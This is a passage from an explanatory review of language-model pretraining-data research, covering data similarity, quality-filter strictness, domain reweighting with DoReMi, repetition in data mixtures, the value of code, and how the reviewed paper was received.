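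The test was demanding, though. With 16 tasks and a cutoff of p < 0.0017, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.72 to be significant. Flan-T5's −0.67 falls just short, and all six of its correlations in the table have the predicted sign. Flan-T5 was also the best performer, and results from a model that does badly on everything can't be used to learn what makes some tasks easier. When the team added two worked examples to the prompt, the KL correlation stayed at −0.64, but three of the others changed sign. So the study rules out a very strong and general link between similarity and performance, but not a moderate one.

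Yauney and colleagues also compared examples within each task, which controls for differences in difficulty between tasks. Questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to any Pile document than those it got wrong. In a finetuned model, they also found no correlation between similarity and correctness, whether they measured similarity to the pretraining data or to the finetuning examples. This is stronger evidence than the comparison across tasks, although it relies only on embedding similarity.

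A further experiment shows why similarity to pretraining data can fail to predict accuracy. Yauney and co-authors used the same Stack Exchange posts but changed the task to classifying whether each was posted before or after noon. The text was as close to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance, since little in a post reveals the time of day. The similarity measures were also inconsistent with one another. On both C4 and the Pile, tasks with higher MAUVE scores, which indicate greater similarity, tended to be further from their closest pretraining document, even though both measures used the same embeddings.

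*LMD3* (2024), a direct response to the study, argues that the right measure can explain a significant part of the variation in performance. The study's embedding-based measures may have been a poor choice, since *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that standard embedding models work badly for selecting pretraining data. In tests on the Pile, much simpler embeddings from models trained on the same data did better.

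*Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance* (2025) reports that similarity accounts for about 80% of the variation in loss (r² = 0.8). But loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is much closer to similarity than question answering is. The comparison also includes extreme cases, such as a model trained on patents predicting patents and one trained on biomedical abstracts predicting film subtitles.

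Yauney and colleagues proposed a more direct test, pretraining models on data chosen to be more or less similar to a task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes this approach with success. Its method embeds benchmark questions and a sample of web documents, scores the documents by how close they are to the questions, and trains a classifier to extend those scores to billions more. Models are then pretrained on the top-ranked documents. With more than 14,000 benchmark questions, a document reached the top 10% only if it was among the closest 0.002% to at least one of them.

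These findings are compatible. Tasks differ in difficulty for many reasons, so similarity to the pretraining data can be a poor guide to which of two tasks a model will do better on, but adding similar text can still improve the score on either one. The domain removals are a crude test of whether similar text helps, because they keep the questions fixed and change the data. The PubMed result fits the idea that it does. The Academic result illustrates that data and questions with the same label may have little in common.

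### Mapping the Pile with benchmarks

Labels such as "Academic" or "Common Crawl" describe where text came from, not what it contains. In *Probing Heterogeneous Pretraining Datasets with Small Curated Datasets*, a preliminary study presented at a 2023 ICML workshop, Yauney, Reif and Mimno tried to describe the contents in more detail. They grouped Pile documents into clusters of similar text, then assigned each document from a set of benchmarks to the cluster with the nearest center. Counting the benchmark documents in each cluster gives a rough description of it, because the benchmarks are curated and their contents are known.

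Some clusters were easy to describe without this help. One contained blog posts and articles about books and writing, and another contained news in Greek, Polish and Spanish. A third was harder to sum up because it mixed embroidery patterns with questions about graphics drivers and Google Maps. Common Crawl covered much of the map, while GitHub covered a narrow area. This supports Longpre and colleagues' description of Common Crawl as varied, though it doesn't show that variety made it useful.

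Yauney and colleagues also found that many clusters contained no benchmark documents, while others contained documents from many benchmarks. They conclude that even broad sets of tests miss much of what is in the pretraining data. The question-answering tests used for the domain removals probably also miss much of it, so a domain that looks worthless may contain text that none of the questions cover.

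Yauney and co-authors leave open whether developers could delete the clusters that no benchmark covers, or whether that text still helps a model learn language in general. The closest evidence is that removing Code & Math barely changed the average. But the model trained on other text in its place, and code is unusual enough that the result may not hold for unrelated prose.

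## How the findings compare with other research, and how they were received

Other researchers have also found that filtering web text helps, but they disagree about how much to remove. Recent results suggest that the right amount depends on how the filter defines quality and how long the model trains. Research on data mixtures also supports using varied web text, but it suggests that code matters more than the domain-removal experiments indicated.

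### How strict should a filter be?

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) had already tested whether stricter filtering keeps improving a model. Gao, who also led the work on the Pile, trained a simple classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2 (web pages linked from Reddit) from raw Common Crawl. The filter drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the page's classifier score, so it kept a few low-scoring pages.

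Six versions of the filter discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. Gao kept every training set at 40 GB by feeding more raw text into the stricter filters. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks by prompting, without finetuning. Accuracy showed no clear trend on some tasks. On most of the others, it rose and then fell as the filter tightened, and the strictest filter was almost never the best.

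Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimize for it. A strict filter keeps pages that look like OpenWebText2 to the classifier, whether or not they are good. To check this, Gao used a second classifier to estimate how many of the remaining pages resembled books. The share stayed about constant until the filter had discarded around 60% of pages, then fell sharply. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, also fell, but only under stricter filters. These results give some support to the idea that quality filters remove book-like text, which might explain the falling Books scores in the C4 experiments. However, the classifier Gao used for filtering was trained on web pages rather than books.

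The C4 models did best at the mildest threshold, which removed only 9% of the text. C4's makers had already removed six-sevenths of the English text in the snapshot, which makes it less surprising that this peak seems much earlier than Gao's. Together, the two rounds of filtering removed about 87% of the English text at the mildest threshold and about 93% at the strictest, which is at the strict end of Gao's range. The comparison is rough because C4's rules remove different pages than a classifier would.

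The best-known case for harsher filtering comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text and compared ways of selecting from it, with the model and training recipe fixed. They first cleaned the text with rules and removed duplicates, then kept only the pages that a classifier scored highest. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

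| Text the classifier learned to favor | Pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

With the best classifier, stricter filtering gave better results over this range, the opposite of the C4 result. The choice of reference text mattered even more than the threshold. The best classifier's reference text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

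The fourth row is closest to the classifier that Longpre and colleagues used. RefinedWeb, a public dataset cleaned only with rules and deduplication, scored 36.9 at the same scale. Keeping the top 10% by resemblance to Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books was barely better than not using a classifier, and resemblance to Wikipedia alone was slightly worse. The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues filtered their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, but it suggests that strict filtering helped so little on C4 partly because the classifier selected the wrong kind of text.

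### Does filtering still help when models train for longer?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power, the best filter is no filter. They drew random samples from the same raw Common Crawl collection and asked which version of a sample gives the best model if cost doesn't matter. On the smallest sample, about 670 million tokens, they tested five filters:

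| Filter | What it keeps | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a language detector rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains after deduplication and Li and colleagues' classifier | 2.1% |

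They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the training text where necessary, and measured loss on three other datasets: C4, a collection of educational web pages, and a set of machine-written texts. The smallest model always had lower loss when trained on filtered text, except perhaps with the harshest filter. From 330 million parameters upwards, training on unfiltered text eventually gave lower loss than using any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

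One objection is that the harshest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model. Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million filtered tokens, and training on the unfiltered text still gave better results. They also tested adding two kinds of junk to the sample. Documents with their words in random order made small models worse, but after about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of this text than without it. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together. The models learned nothing useful from random strings of letters, but larger models learned to limit the harm.

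Unfiltered text needs much more training to outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules when the sample is larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, about three over a 2-billion-token sample and about ten over a 10-billion-token sample. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never outperformed the filtered text on the largest sample.

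Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for the full 240 trillion tokens to beat the RefinedWeb version. They got about 10³⁰ operations both when they fixed the ratio of training tokens to parameters and when they fixed the number of passes at four. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, two thousand times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate extends results from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger, so it could be far off. It also applies only to RefinedWeb's rules, because they didn't test the other filters on larger samples.

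For comparison, a standard estimate of training cost is six operations per parameter per token. For each of Longpre and colleagues' models, this gives

6 × 1.5 billion × 185 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations,

about 600 million times less than the projected crossover. The two studies don't conflict. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computing power is scarce. The C4 models also had enough text to avoid heavy repetition. And because their "unfiltered" baseline was the already cleaned C4, Longpre and colleagues were, in Mohri and colleagues' terms, comparing filtered text with more heavily filtered text.

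Longer training would probably make the strict C4 filters less attractive. If the same models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, full C4 and the version with the mildest filter would each be equivalent to about 1.5 trillion fresh tokens, by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text. The version with the strictest filter would be equivalent to only 1.1 trillion. At the actual training length, the difference was about 2%.

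### Reweighting domains instead of removing them

Developers more often need to decide how much of a domain to include than whether to remove it entirely. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as Longpre and colleagues' paper, proposed a way to set these proportions using two small models.

They first train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture. They then train a second model of the same size and regularly check how much worse it is than the reference model on each domain. This gap is called the excess loss. A large gap means that the domain is learnable but the second model hasn't learned it yet, so the method gives that domain more weight:

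new weight of domain i ∝ old weight × e^(excess loss on domain i)

The weights are rescaled to add up to 1, with a small correction so that none reaches zero. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for a large model. The table shows the result for the Pile, with its 22 sources grouped into Longpre and colleagues' nine domains:

| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
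| Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWeb | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Social | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Academic | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| Books | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Code & Math | 15.5% | 3.5% |
| PubMed | 19.2% | 1.6% |
| Legal | 8.1% | 0.8% |

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher than one trained on the default mixture, averaged over five tests, four of them question answering. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

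The large share for Common Crawl agrees with the domain-removal experiments, in which removing Common Crawl did the most harm. The default mixture here contained much less of it than Longpre and colleagues' baseline (11% compared with 27%), so there was more to gain from increasing it. The result for books seems to conflict with those experiments, in which removing books did the second most harm, though a model may need some books without needing 9%. When Xie and colleagues applied their method to the dataset behind GLaM, it gave books 17%, close to the 20% that GLaM's developers had chosen by testing on actual tasks.

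PubMed's share of the training data fell by more than 90%, yet the large model predicted text from all 22 sources better than before, including biomedical papers. Removing PubMed completely had lowered biomedical scores by 5.8%. A small amount of specialist text may provide much of the benefit, though none of the five tests was biomedical.

The exact weights are not very reliable. When Xie and colleagues used small models with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the method mainly favored OpenWebText2 over Common Crawl. The general conclusion still holds, because both are varied web text.

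Adding curated sources also helps less when the web text is better. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific preprints and code. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, this raised the average score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was their own filtered dataset. Longpre and colleagues' advice to include as many sources as possible may therefore apply only to web text of the quality available in 2023. Li and colleagues still added code and mathematics for their largest run because they wanted the model to be good at both.

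### Do small experiments carry over to larger runs?

There is good evidence that findings about filters carry over from small models to larger ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several scales and found that results for models with 1.4 billion parameters closely tracked those for models with 7 billion (a correlation of 0.96). This is encouraging for Longpre and colleagues' findings, which come from 1.5-billion-parameter models, although models with 7 billion parameters are still small.

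Mixtures are harder because some sources run out. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best proportions for mixing a small, good source with web text. The small source was either WikiText, which has 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, or a similar amount of biomedical abstracts. They trained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters and measured loss only on the small source.

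With WikiText, the best mixture for the largest model over 3.74 billion training tokens was 85% web text and 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes through WikiText. A run with 1/16 as many training tokens suggested using no web text, because training only on WikiText would take about two passes through it in the shorter run but 32 in the full one.

Their solution is to shrink the small source in proportion to the run. If T is the number of training tokens, h the share from the small source and n its size, the model reads that source T × h / n times, so dividing both T and n by 16 leaves the number of readings unchanged. With this correction, the share of web text chosen from the short run was within 10 percentage points of the best share, compared with an error of 85 points without it. For the smallest model, the correction made the result worse because it left too little text to learn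 from. Several uncorrected runs of increasing length also gave good predictions, but four of them took almost as much compute as the full run.

Zhou and colleagues used one run per setting and didn't test the models on any tasks, but their results still show a limit of Longpre and colleagues' domain-removal experiments. The models in those experiments didn't need to repeat any of the Pile, so the results mostly measure the value of fresh text. A model trained on trillions of tokens would have to repeat Wikipedia or the Pile's books many times, and each extra pass would add less.

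### What code contributes

The domain removals did not show how code affects tasks other than question answering. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) estimated its effect on a wider range of tasks. They compared 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters and known training mixtures, rather than training a large set of new ones. Thirty of these models came from DataDecide, a project that includes models trained with code, mathematics or Reddit text left out.

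They started from a standard scaling law, which predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = L∞ + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The exponent β determines how quickly more text reduces the loss. Hamidieh and colleagues let β vary with the mixture, so a token of code could help more on one test and less on another.

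On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, β was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture and 0.18 for those trained without code. Doubling the data therefore cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 27% for the first group but only 12% for the second. A law that accounted for the mixture also made much better predictions for unseen models, explaining 92% of the variation on HumanEval, compared with 41% for the standard law.

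They also looked for pairs of domains that help more together than their separate effects would suggest. Code with science and code with mathematics were the strongest pairs. Longpre and colleagues couldn't have found such effects, because they removed one domain at a time and treated code and mathematics as a single domain.

These estimates are correlations among models that also differ in other ways. The mixtures also vary less than the number of models suggests, because two underlying patterns account for 95% of the variation. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore trained small models on mixtures that their law predicted would be good or bad for three tests. The good mixture beat the bad one every time. For models with 150 million parameters, it reduced the error in predicting HumanEval answers by 17% compared with an equal mixture of all domains, while the bad mixture raised it by 22%. Other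 predictions were less reliable. For models with 30 million parameters, the mixture predicted to be good for following instructions was 4% worse than the equal one.

Code clearly matters for programming and probably for some other tasks, so the small loss from removing Code & Math does not justify leaving it out.

### Reception

Surveys of training data cite Longpre and colleagues' award-winning paper. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) draws on it most, citing it as evidence that quality filtering usually helps despite reducing the amount of data, that mixing domains is beneficial, and that toxicity filters make models worse at other things. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), which Longpre co-wrote, mentions work by Longpre from 2023, probably this paper, among studies of how to reduce bias and toxicity.

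Later papers have reported the exceptions less often than the main findings. Wang, Zhong and colleagues don't mention that scores on Books fell at every filter threshold or that quality filtering came with more toxic output. They do balance the claim about filtering with Gao's warning that strict filters can hurt. They also repeat the conclusion that high-quality, diverse domains help most, without noting that the experiments never varied diversity separately. Zhou and colleagues cite the paper to support the claim that web text helps models generalize and acts as regularization, discouraging memorization. The experiments that removed domains are relevant to generalization, but they did not test whether web text acts as regularization.

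The closest thing to criticism concerns the paper's scope. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) object that earlier studies, including the one by Yauney and co-authors, covered only data curation and only a few sources, mostly in English.

The later experiments on filtering and mixtures are not replications. Li and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues used different classifiers and started from raw web text, while Xie and colleagues changed the Pile's proportions without removing any domain. The DataDecide developers came closest to repeating the domain removals, but they started from a different dataset. These studies can support or weaken the general conclusions, but they can't show whether a particular result, such as the fall in Books scores, would appear in a second run.
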